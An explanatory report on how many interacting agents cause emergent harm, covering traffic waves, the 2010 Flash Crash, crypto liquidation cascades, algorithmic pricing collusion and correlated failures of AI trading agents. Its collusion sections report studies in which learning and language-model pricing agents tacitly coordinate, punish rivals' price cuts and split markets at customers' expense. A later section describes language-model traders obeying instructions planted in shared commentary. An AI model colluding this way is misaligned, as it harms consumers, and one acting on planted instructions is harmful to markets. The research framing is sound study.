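These estimates rest on recordings of automated cars following one another, but nobody has observed a motorway full of them. The data also combine robotaxi prototypes with ordinary cars using adaptive cruise control. Many of the high-speed recordings come from different roads than the low-speed ones, so some of the apparent effect of speed may come from the road. Lyu and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should improve how their cars respond to speed changes by the car ahead, rather than lengthen the gaps between cars, because longer gaps would reduce capacity and might not stop the amplification.

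### Twenty minutes on 6 May 2010

In markets, a large sale can set off a crash, much as one car's slowdown can set off a traffic jam. The best-known example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index. All times are New York time.

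1. Prices were already falling because of worries about European government debt, and buyers were becoming scarce. Standing offers to buy the E-mini shrank from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 pm.
2. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in its shares. The program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume and ignored both price and time.
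3. High-frequency traders were among the first buyers and built up a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 pm they sold about 2,000 of these. In the same minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, over a third of the total. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.
4. Other buyers withdrew. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 pm, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Standing offers to buy fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.
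5. At 2:45:28 pm, an automatic safeguard at the exchange, CME, stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

The crash had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Many firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved too far, and people had to decide whether it was safe to resume trading. With so few offers left, some orders went through at prices ranging from a cent or less to $100,000 a share. Most shares were back near their earlier prices by 3 pm. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier.

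The regulators compared the rapid trading in step 4 to passing a hot potato. Each fast trader wanted to hold very little, so it resold what it had just bought, often to another fast trader doing the same. This produced a lot of volume but hardly any lasting purchases.

The fund's program did not distinguish sales to new investors from trades among fast traders. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, it tried to sell 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then passed the same contracts around until volume reached 100,000, it tried to sell 9,000, though no new investor had arrived to buy them. Volume is normally a reasonable sign of how much a market can absorb, but here it rose because the market was failing to absorb the sales.

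### Rival explanations of the crash

The regulators' account gives the fund's order a central role. CME objected the next day that the order had made up a small share of trading, and that the fund sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising again. The regulators' own figures support the second point, since the program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts when the price reached its low. The order alone can't explain the collapse, because the market took a larger amount from the same seller a few minutes later without falling.

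The data firm Nanex also examined the fund's trades. It argued that the program mostly waited for buyers to accept its offers instead of selling at their bid prices, and that fast traders did the aggressive selling.

For *The Flash Crash* (2017), Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues used the exchange's confidential records, which identified the account behind each trade. They found that the 16 high-frequency traders didn't change how they traded when prices fell. These traders held few contracts, and only for short periods, so they could not absorb a large, lasting sale. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers concluded that high-frequency traders hadn't triggered the crash but had made it worse.

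This fits the example of the line of cars, in which no car does anything unusual. It also means a supervisor watching those 16 accounts for odd behaviour would have found none.

Other researchers looked for the weakness elsewhere:

- David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued in 2011 that market makers had been losing money to better-informed traders for hours, which drove them out. They proposed a measure of this risk that they said had given a warning. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko replied in 2014 that the measure peaked only after the crash.
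- Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen found that arbitrage between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index broke down about a minute before the worst of the fall. Buyers in one market then no longer supported prices in the other.
- American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, in 2015 with spoofing the E-mini and contributing to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing the following year. However, Sarao's program had been off since about 2:40 pm, and Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin concluded in 2017 that it was highly unlikely to have caused the crash.

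Most of these explanations are compatible. Buyers were already scarce, a program sold without regard to price, and the fastest traders couldn't hold what it sold. The explanations differ mainly in which of these they call the cause. That affects who deserves blame, but the market might well have avoided the crash if any one of the three had been missing.

The pause is some of the best evidence of a feedback loop. Five seconds was too short for most people to learn anything new about the value of American companies, but it let buy orders arrive while the fast traders couldn't react to one another. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the price might have turned then anyway.

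### Crashes too fast for people

The Flash Crash lasted minutes, long enough for people to watch it. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), Neil Johnson and colleagues claimed that much faster crashes were common. They searched American share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for cases in which a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or about 14 per trading day.

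They also found that events lasting less than about a second had a different spread of sizes from longer ones. They interpreted this as a sudden change from a market in which people and machines interact to one with only machines. People need time to notice a threat as well as to respond to it. A chess grandmaster, in their example, takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that the king is in danger. In a faster market, they suggest, crowds of programs with similar strategies compete with one another, and their orders pile up on the same side of the market.

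The evidence that interacting machines caused these events is weaker than the evidence that the events happened. Price records don't show who traded, so Johnson and colleagues inferred an all-machine market from the events' speed and the change in their sizes. Tobias Braun and colleagues examined such events order by order in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (2018) and found that one large order accounted for most of the price change in at least 60% of them. A single order can use up all the nearby offers in a few milliseconds without any response from other programs, and a person may have sent it. Feedback between machines could have been the main cause in the remaining events, which make up at most 40%.

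John Cartlidge and Dave Cliff looked for the same change in the laboratory, where they knew who was trading. In *Exploring the "robot phase transition" in experimental human-algorithmic markets* (2012) and related work, small groups of people and trading programs traded in one simulated market. Cartlidge and Cliff varied how quickly the programs could act, from much faster than a person to deliberately slow.

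When the programs were faster than people, both began to trade more with their own kind. Another of the group's experiments found that faster programs could make the market less efficient, so traders missed more of the possible gains. These results support the idea that speed can separate machines from people in a shared market, but they don't show that the separation causes crashes. The experiments used a few volunteers trading for a few minutes, in conditions very different from those of a stock exchange.

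### Forced selling in October 2025

Simple programs were enough to cause a more recent cascade. On many cryptocurrency exchanges, traders borrow to make larger bets. Someone with $10 can hold $100 worth of Bitcoin, and a 10% fall in its price would wipe out their money. To protect the lender, the exchange's software sells the position before that happens. This sale, called a *liquidation*, pushes the price down further, which can trigger more liquidations.

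Suppose each dollar of forced selling lowers the price enough to force another *g* dollars of sales. An initial sale of one dollar then leads to total sales of 1 + *g* + *g*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *g*) if *g* is below 1. The total is $2 when *g* is 0.5 and $10 when *g* is 0.9. If *g* is 1 or more, the selling continues until new buyers arrive or no positions are left to liquidate. Because *g* depends on how many buyers there are, it can rise from 0.5 to 1 when half of them withdraw, even if the borrowers' positions stay the same.

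On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin, which had traded at around $122,000 earlier that day, fell below $105,000. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidations in 24 hours, the most it had ever recorded, affecting about 1.6 million traders. It said the true total was probably higher, because the exchange Binance reports at most one liquidation per second. Some smaller coins briefly lost most of their value.

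Another automatic rule may have made things worse. When a liquidated trader's money doesn't cover the loss, some exchanges close other customers' profitable positions to make up the difference. Some of those positions belonged to market makers, who used them to offset holdings elsewhere. Losing that protection gave them a reason to stop trading when buyers were most needed.

Under the second rule, Binance valued some collateral, the assets that borrowers pledge, at prices on its own exchange. One such asset, a token called USDe that aims to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents there while staying close to a dollar elsewhere. Traders who had pledged it lost their positions because of the Binance price. Binance paid roughly $283 million in compensation but denied that the mispricing had caused the crash, saying the worst of it came about 15 minutes after the market's low point.

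News of a tariff threat set off this price drop, whereas the waves on the circular track needed no trigger. The threat gave people a reason to sell, so prices would have fallen somewhat even without forced liquidations. The liquidation record can't show how much, since traders who lost their positions might have sold by choice an hour later.

### How far traffic resembles a market

On roads and in markets, agents that behave normally can turn a small disturbance into a large one because each responds to the others' responses. The disturbance grows when each agent passes on slightly more than it received, and the increase can be too small to notice in any single agent. A car with room in front of it, or a buyer with money who is willing to wait, can help everyone by absorbing a disturbance without passing it on. But other drivers cut into the gap, and the buyer may lose money if the price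 keeps falling.

The comparison between traffic and markets fails because disturbances spread differently in each. A car responds mainly to the one in front, so a wave moves back along the road more slowly than a person can cycle, and a controller further upstream has minutes to prepare. In a market, every trader sees a new price at almost the same moment, so the whole market can react together, and there is no line of traders in which to place a single agent to damp the disturbance.

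Cars can't leave a motorway when traffic gets difficult, but market makers can cancel their offers within milliseconds. The cars that damp a jam therefore stay in it, whereas the disturbance that market makers are absorbing can cause them to withdraw. However, a low price attracts new buyers, and nothing similar helps to clear a jam. This may be why the E-mini recovered in minutes while some traffic waves travel for tens of kilometres.

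A five-second trading halt gave buyers time to enter the futures market, but stopping every car on a motorway to prevent a jam would cause one.

Damping also has a different aim in markets than in traffic. Nobody benefits from stop-and-start traffic, so engineers can try to remove every wave. But some price falls are correct, because the company or currency is now worth less. If a market damped every fall, people would keep buying at prices that were too high, and no program can reliably distinguish correct falls from others in the first few seconds.

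## Collusion between pricing and trading algorithms

Pricing programs can coordinate so well that all the sellers using them gain at their customers' expense, whereas traffic jams and flash crashes hurt most of the agents that cause them.

*Tacit collusion* means that prices or trades stay at a jointly profitable level without the parties agreeing or communicating. For example, two petrol stations on the same road might both charge a few cents more than they would if they competed hard. Neither cuts its price to win the other's customers, because the other would match the cut and both would earn less.

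Economists measure how far sellers have got with a *profit index*:

index = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what a seller earns when every seller picks its best price for the current round. Monopoly profit is what it would earn if all the sellers set prices together to maximise their total profit. The index is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level. If competitive profit is 10, monopoly profit is 20 and a seller earns 17, the index is (17 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10), or 0.7.

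A high index doesn't prove collusion, because sellers that are bad at setting prices may also charge too much. In that case, a cleverer rival could undercut them and keep the extra profit. Researchers distinguish the two cases by forcing one seller to cut its price and watching how the others respond.

### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*) simulated two sellers of similar products that set prices using Q-learning, an algorithm that is simple and slow by today's standards. Each seller's program chose one of 15 prices per round and remembered only the two prices from the round before. For each of the 225 possible combinations of those two prices, the program kept a score for each of its own 15 prices, or 3,375 scores in all.

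A score estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After every round, the program updates one score:

new score = (1 − *α*) × old score + *α* × (profit this round + *δ* × best score in the next situation)

Here *α* sets how fast new experience replaces old, and *δ*, which is slightly below 1, sets how much future profit counts. Suppose *δ* is 0.95 and both sellers earn 17 a round. Earning that forever is worth 17 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or 340. A price cut might earn 22 this round but lead to a situation worth only 330, because the rival's response lowers profits for a while. The score for cutting then settles at 22 + 0.95 × 330 = 335.5, which is less than 340, so the program leaves its price alone even though it has no model of a rival.

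Early on, the programs mostly chose prices at random to try everything. In the main experiment, they still chose randomly 67% of the time after 100,000 rounds, but only about 2% of the time after a million. A run ended once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

Over 1,000 runs, the average index was 0.85. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round. From one common starting price, that second cut was typically about 13%, whether the first had been large or small. The first program also kept its price low in that round, as if anticipating retaliation. In most cases prices returned to their earlier level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the first program's future profits by 3–4% on average and was almost never profitable. Programs without a memory of past prices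 can't retaliate, and they earned little more than the competitive profit.

The programs started out identical, but the runs ended differently. The two programs settled on the same constant price in 28% of runs and on different constant prices in 37%. In the rest, prices cycled. This dependence on history is part of why Anagnou and Salge count the pattern as a norm.

### One petrol station or two

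German petrol stations provide the main evidence from outside the laboratory. Pricing software that learns from results became widely available to them in 2017, but nobody published a list of which stations used it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of three such measures jumped within four weeks.

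In local markets with two stations, margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices) didn't change when only one station adopted the software. When both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38%. Average prices rose by 4 cents per litre, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. Stations with no local competitor saw no significant change.

The comparison with monopolists matters because the software might have raised margins by forecasting demand better, which would also have helped stations without competitors. The timing also fits learning, since margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a pair had adopted the software. By then, stations in these pairs had become more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

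The method may partly explain why adopters reacted fast, because a station that begins to react faster to its rivals is more likely to be counted as an adopter. It doesn't explain why adopters matched only price cuts, or why margins rose.

The published version of the study, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), extends the result to markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted pricing algorithms. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), give the revised figures in an article of the same title. Margins were about 15% higher for adopters in general, and almost 40% higher in small markets where every station adopted. Clark and Ershov stress that there is no direct evidence of unlawful conduct by any company.

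### Traders that hold back

Trading programs can also collude, sometimes without threatening each other. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated two traders that used Q-learning and knew an asset's true value. The traders profit by buying below that value, but large orders push the price up towards it. They earn more in total if both buy modestly, because the price stays low, but either can gain at the other's expense by buying heavily.

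The outcome depended on noise, the random orders from other people that also move the price. With little noise, the index was about 0.75, which meant profits only about 10% above the competitive level. The traders kept orders small by punishing large ones, much as the sellers in Calvano's experiment punished price cuts. When Dou and colleagues removed the previous round's price from the traders' memory, the index fell to zero.

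When there was a lot of noise, the traders again earned more than the competitive profit, but not through punishment. Suppose a bold order earns 10 on average and a cautious one earns 8, but luck adds 30 to the bold order's result or subtracts 30 from it. A trader whose first bold order loses 20 may never place another, so it never learns that it was unlucky. A trader whose first bold order gains 40 keeps placing them, and its estimate falls to the true average of 10. Because only the underestimates persist, both traders drift towards caution. Errors that many agents share usually profit none of them, but this one profits both traders because their cautious orders move the price less.

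| | Little noise | A lot of noise |
|---|---|---|
| What limits the size of orders | Fear of punishment | Over-cautious learning |
| If one trader is forced to buy heavily | Both buy heavily next round and earn less | The other doesn't react |
| Effect of adding noise | Lower profits | Higher profits |
| Who mainly pays | Investors who ignore news about the asset's value | People who trade at random |

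Calvano and colleagues would probably not call the noisy case collusion, because they reserve the word for high profits sustained by rewards and punishments. Both mechanisms do similar harm to others, making the market harder to trade in and its prices less informative about the asset's value.

Later work by the same three researchers gave the traders some ability to plan. According to slides Goldstein (2026) presented at a European Central Bank forum, these traders learned to buy aggressively together, which created a bubble, and then to sell together, which ended it in something like a crash. The slides don't show how often this happened or how large the bubbles were.

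### Language models as sellers

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes two practical obstacles for earlier pricing algorithms, which often need long training and may be exploitable by competitors. Language models largely avoid the long training because they can start setting prices from a page of instructions.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that sellers using these models to set prices quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level on their own. Innocuous-looking phrases in the instructions substantially affected how high prices went. Concerns about setting off a price war contributed to the high prices. The researchers updated the study in August 2026 without changing its conclusion.

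How a company sets up the model may matter as much as the wording. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. That makes undercutting very tempting, and most ordinary learning algorithms ended up close to cost. In 25 of 28 pairings of seven such algorithms, prices were near the competitive level after ten million rounds. (Two copies of one of them, UCB, stayed near the highest price allowed.)

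The researchers then compared two ways of using a language model. In one, the model received the full recent history of prices, including the rival's, and set a price every round. When both sellers used this method, they kept prices high. In the other, the model received a summary of past results and, every 25 rounds, set the probability of the seller charging each price. When both sellers used this method, prices moved towards the competitive level. The two methods differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the different outcomes. Bichler and colleagues point out that a raw record of the rival's prices makes a high-price convention easy to maintain.

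Sellers with different set-ups could still keep prices above cost. In some pairings, one seller held a high price and the other learned to charge slightly less and take the customers. The first seller occasionally cut its price briefly to win some sales, then raised it again. A regulator looking for steady, matching prices would miss this pattern.

Companies would have a reason to switch to language models even if they didn't intend to collude, because the models earned more than ordinary learning algorithms, which spend a long time experimenting. Most of this advantage disappeared against algorithms that could calculate what every other price would have earned.

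Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing up the market. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models sold several goods and began to specialise in different ones, without exchanging messages. It also cites a study by Affonso (2026) in which platforms and sellers each learned to exploit the biases of shopping agents, which are programs that buy on a customer's behalf. The platforms' and sellers' separate strategies reinforced each other.

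### Slow learners, simple markets and identical programs

Most of these results come from simplified markets with slow algorithms that all work in the same way. This is a fair criticism of them, and the German study partly addresses it.

With mid-range settings, Calvano's programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. At one price change every five minutes, that would take eight years. Their profits began to rise well before then, but the early gains were modest. In Germany, margins rose after about a year. A station that changed its price ten times a day would have had fewer than 4,000 rounds by then, so its software probably didn't learn the way Calvano's programs did. Clark and Ershov note that commercial systems begin by training on past data, which may explain why margins rose sooner. The German results therefore support the prediction that prices rise when every seller uses learning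 software, but they are weak evidence for the learning process in Calvano's experiments.

People can also take a long time to learn to coordinate. *Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026) describes petrol retailers that went through three years of price wars and experiments before they settled on a way of signalling prices that raised all their profits. Slow learning is less of an obstacle in financial markets. At 1,000 rounds a second, the shortest of Dou's simulations, at about 20 million rounds, would take under six hours, and the longest, at about 50 billion, would take more than a year and a half.

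Calvano and colleagues also tested more complicated versions of their market. The index fell from 0.85 to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Random swings in demand lowered it to between 0.70 and 0.80, and a competitor that entered and left at random brought it below 0.60. They didn't test lasting changes in one seller's costs, which could make a justified price cut look like cheating. Real petrol stations face all these complications, and margins still rose. But conditions in Germany favour collusion. Petrol differs little between stations, and since 2013 stations have had to report every price change immediately to a public database, so each program can see what its rivals charge. Collusion may be much harder for sellers that negotiate prices in private.

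The most serious objection concerns identical programs. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that studies usually assume identical or nearly identical agents, whereas real companies use different models, instructions and data. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs that had each learned with a different partner, the index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20. With further learning, it recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. But the new partners still used the same algorithm.

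Dou and colleagues also gave their traders identical settings. They argue that real traders may converge on similarly basic algorithms, because anyone who adopted a better one would start a contest that left all of them with little profit. But trading firms have raced each other for speed even though the race was costly to all of them, which suggests they would compete over algorithms too.

The mixed pairings of language models show that sellers needn't be alike to keep prices above cost. There is no field evidence on this because the German data don't show whether neighbouring stations bought the same software. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities carry out a census to find out.

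### Laws that look for an agreement

Competition law in most countries forbids agreements to raise prices, not high prices as such. Courts have usually looked for communication between competitors, because a high price can have many innocent causes and nobody can inspect the pricing rule a manager has in mind. Existing law covers companies that agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement. In 2015, for example, American prosecutors charged David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, with fixing prices in this way.

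When programs learn to collude by themselves, there is no meeting or message to find. According to Clark and Ershov, a company that independently buys pricing software breaks no competition law in most jurisdictions. Some critics think the law is right. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, argues that collusion means a secret agreement, so traders who never agreed to anything can't be guilty of it. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for a similar reason. This is a sound point about blame, but drivers still pay the higher petrol prices.

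Investigators can test software in ways they can't test people. Calvano and colleagues suggest that agencies demand a company's algorithm and run it in a simulated copy of its market. An agency could then simulate a rival's price cut and see whether the algorithm retaliates. It would be hard to decide what counts as guilty behaviour, since competing firms also match a rival's lower prices. The test would also miss Dou's over-cautious trading algorithms, which never retaliate. To test a language model, the agency would need the whole set-up, including the model's inputs and how often it acts.

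Courts and legislators have so far mostly dealt with an easier case, in which competitors use the same supplier. Lawyers call this *hub and spoke* because the supplier, as the hub, can coordinate customers who never speak to each other. Tenants and others filed more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software recommends rents. The US Justice Department also sued, and in November 2025 it proposed a settlement that would stop RealPage from using rival landlords' private data to recommend current rents. New York had already passed a law against setting rents with software that pools landlords' data. In 2025, however, a federal appeals court rejected a case against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed the same pricing software, ruling that the separate licences did not in themselves restrain competition.

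Amendments to California's competition law, the Cartwright Act, took effect in January 2026. They prohibit using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing anyone into adopting the prices it recommends. They also make it easier to bring a case, because a complaint that plausibly alleges a conspiracy no longer has to rule out that the companies acted independently.

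On 22 June 2026, drivers sued owners and franchisors of petrol stations in California under the new law. They claim that the stations let a shared algorithm with access to confidential data set prices, according to *California's New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. PYMNTS reports that the drivers blame the algorithm for increases of up to 30 cents a gallon in some areas. ArentFox Schiff describes court rulings on such claims as mixed.

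The amended law still requires a conspiracy or coercion, and it covers only algorithms that companies share. If two stations each trained their own program on public prices, and both programs learned that undercutting leads to a price war, drivers would pay more and the Act would probably not apply.

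## Failures that strike many agents at once

Pricing programs that respond alike can all profit from it. More often, agents that respond alike lose together. A *correlated failure* consists of errors or stoppages that hit many agents together because they share a cause or a way of responding. It can come about in three ways:

- In a *common-cause* failure, one fault affects many agents directly. If a map supplier marks a closed street as open, every car that uses the map may drive into the roadworks.
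- In a *common-response* failure, the event itself does little harm and each agent's reaction would be sensible for one agent, but too many react at once. A robotaxi that stops at a dark traffic light and asks for help delays a few cars, but a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 had many of them asking together.
- In a *cascade*, one agent's failure brings on the next, as when forced sales of cryptocurrency in October 2025 lowered prices and triggered more forced sales.

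These three differ in what one agent would have done without the others. After a common cause, it would have failed anyway. In a common response, it would have done the same thing without causing harm, and in a cascade it would have kept working normally. The distinction matters because no agent is faulty in a common response, so repairing a fault does not help. Real events often combine the three.

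### When everyone uses the better program

*Monoculture* is reliance by many agents on the same or very similar models, software or data. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical plants. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that monoculture can do harm even without a rare shock like this, and even when the program that everyone adopts is better than what it replaced.

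They used the example of hiring. Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom can do the job, and the firms choose in random order. A human interviewer ranks the capable applicant first 70% of the time and last otherwise, and the two firms' interviewers err independently. A screening program is right 85% of the time but gives both firms the same ranking. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the capable applicant.

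| | Other firm uses an interviewer | Other firm uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm uses an interviewer** | 45.5% | 40.3% |
| **This firm uses the program** | 55.3% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the program whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm then hires the capable applicant 42.5% of the time, when it could have done so 45.5% of the time if both had used interviewers. With two interviewers, the firm that chooses second often finds the applicant its rival overlooked, so one of them hires the capable applicant 91% of the time. With a shared program, the second firm repeats the first one's mistake, and the figure falls to 85%. Monoculture isn't always harmful, since a program that was right more than 91% of the time would leave both firms better off. But neither firm can tell whether sharing a program will hurt them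 by testing the program on its own.

### Why adding agents stops helping

A crowd's average guess is often better than most of the individual guesses because people's errors partly cancel out. Errors cancel out less when they are correlated.

Suppose *N* agents estimate the same quantity, and each agent's error has variance σ² (its average squared size, if errors average zero). Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The variance of the total error is the sum of *N* terms of σ², one for each agent, and *N*(*N* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the mean error:

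(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

The term containing *N* shrinks as agents join, but ρσ² stays the same. With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.3, the variance is 0.37 for ten agents and 0.3007 for a thousand. *N* independent agents would have a variance of 1/*N*, so a thousand correlated agents reduce the variance only as much as about 3.3 independent agents would (1 ÷ 0.3007), and ten reduce it as much as 2.7 would.

Real correlations can be higher. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a measurement in which ten language models forecasting in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. By the formula, this implies a correlation of about 0.7.

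A better model can raise or lower the floor, ρσ². Its smaller errors lower σ², but ρ rises if its remaining errors resemble those of other good models. If σ² halves while ρ doubles, the floor stays the same and a large crowd is no more accurate than before.

### More capable models that trade alike

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in language models acting as traders. They gave seven models from four companies the same 64 market scenarios, which varied in the asset's recent trend, its volatility, analysts' views, and the gap between its price and its true value.

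A trader who sees an asset priced at $100 but worth $120 should buy it, which pushes the price towards the value. The researchers estimated how strongly each model responded to the gap between price and value, and subtracted that response. They then measured how closely the models' remaining responses, such as reactions to the trend, moved together across all 21 pairs of models.

The remainders were more correlated in pairs of more capable models. Two factors together accounted for 58% of the variation between pairs: capability, measured by a general test of knowledge and reasoning, and whether the two models came from the same company. Company by itself made no significant difference. Averaging the remainders of more models from the panel could not reduce the variance below about 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model. By this measure, averaging the whole panel reduces variance about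 as much as averaging two independent models.

The panel has only seven models, and each appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model could shift the result. The most capable, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also well behind the best models now available. The remainder isn't all error, because two good traders may both react sensibly to the same trend, and some of the rise in correlation may reflect agreement on the right answer.

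Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in a single asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. Some of the traders were copies of one language model, and the rest bought and sold at random. The price tracked the value better as the share of language-model traders rose. When every trader was a language model, the average error was 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 with Sonnet. Sonnet did worst, apparently because it placed the smallest orders for a given gap between price and value.

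The result reversed when every agent read the same misleading commentary. In each round, eight comments claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. When the true value rose to 120, an agent that believed the comments would estimate it at 92 to 96 and, with the price near 100, sell when it should have bought. In a market made up entirely of language models, errors reached five to seven times those in a market of random traders. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders pushed the price the right way, compared with 54% of Haiku's and 68% of Gemini's. With neutral commentary, 100% of all three models' orders did.

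This clearly shows that a shared source can turn accurate traders into harmful ones, but it is weaker evidence that better models make markets riskier. Every agent in a run was a copy of the same model reading the same comments, and no run gave the agents different comments, so the experiment can't separate the effect of similar models from that of similar information. The comments also contained instructions, which ordinary news does not. The market also had no informed investors who could profit by buying far below the true value, as some would in a real market.

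### How many similar traders make a crash

Agents that make the same mistake together do little damage if the market is much bigger than they are. Wang and Saxena estimated how large the agents must be, relative to the market, to become dangerous. They first gave three models a position of 300 shares and an unsourced report that the company was under investigation for its accounting. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash always sold, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares.

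The researchers then simulated an hour of trading in a thinly traded stock worth $100. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, at staggered times, using the probabilities measured for the real models. Other traders bought whenever the price fell below $100, and bought more the further it fell. A drop of at least 5% counted as a crash. Without agents, the fake report lowered the price by 0.1%.

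| DeepSeek agents | Runs that crashed after the fake report |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 150 | 30% |
| 200 | 92% |
| 300 or more | 100% |

Two hundred agents held a total of 60,000 shares. The market could have absorbed a sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes with a fall of only 2.6%. The agents caused a larger fall with fewer shares because each sold everything in one order, and all the orders arrived within four minutes. Selling on bad news is a common response because one investor who sells 300 shares harms nobody.

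Cascades also occurred. DeepSeek agents that were already losing money tended to sell when the price fell, which deepened crashes that began elsewhere. With 400 DeepSeek agents, a 9.2% fall became 17.3%. When they made a decision every minute instead of every four minutes, the fall reached 35.9%. Luna agents never traded on price changes alone, and the fall stayed at 9.2%.

The number of agents needed to cause a crash depends on the size of the market. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents always caused one. Wang and Saxena point out that this is about 1% of the AI trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026. The comparison holds only if those accounts own the same stock and follow the same model, but real investors own many different stocks. How steeply the risk rises is more informative than the number of agents, because a test with 100 agents would have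 found almost no danger, while 300 made a crash certain.

Testing models on past events can also mislead. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when it read the original tweet, often because it recognised the hoax. It sold in 96% when the tweet said "the President" instead of Obama's name.

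### Models that don't follow the herd

Hansen and Lee (2025), economists at the Federal Reserve, reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated classic experiments on herd behaviour with language models in place of people. The models relied mainly on private information and followed market trends less than people do, so wider use of AI advice might lead to fewer bubbles.

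Both results can be true because herding differs from correlated error. *Critical Market Crashes* describes herding as playing down one's own information and copying people who acted earlier. Experimenters test for it by giving each participant a separate hint and watching whether they ignore it. Agents that never copy one another can still all make the same trade if their hints come from one source. In the market with misleading commentary, agents didn't need to copy one another to make the same mistake, because they had all read the same eight comments. A market of language models might therefore have fewer slow bubbles and more sudden shared mistakes.

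The resistance to herding also depends on instructions. Suppose each hint is right 70% of the time, good and bad shares are equally common, and the price hasn't moved. Two traders have bought on good hints, and a third gets a bad one. The bad hint cancels one of the good ones, which leaves a 70% chance that the share is good, so the third trader should buy too. Hansen and Lee found they could get models to herd in this optimal way by explicitly guiding them to maximise profit. Owners of trading agents are likely to give them similar guidance.

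Other evidence suggests that models do copy opinions they are shown. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, contrast the Federal Reserve's result with a study in which models largely repeated whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even a fake one. They conclude that nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets.

### One fault in every Waymo

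The cars in a robotaxi fleet run the same software by design, so one defect can affect them all. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. A recall of 3,871 vehicles followed. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The report lists the defect as present in 100% of the recalled vehicles.

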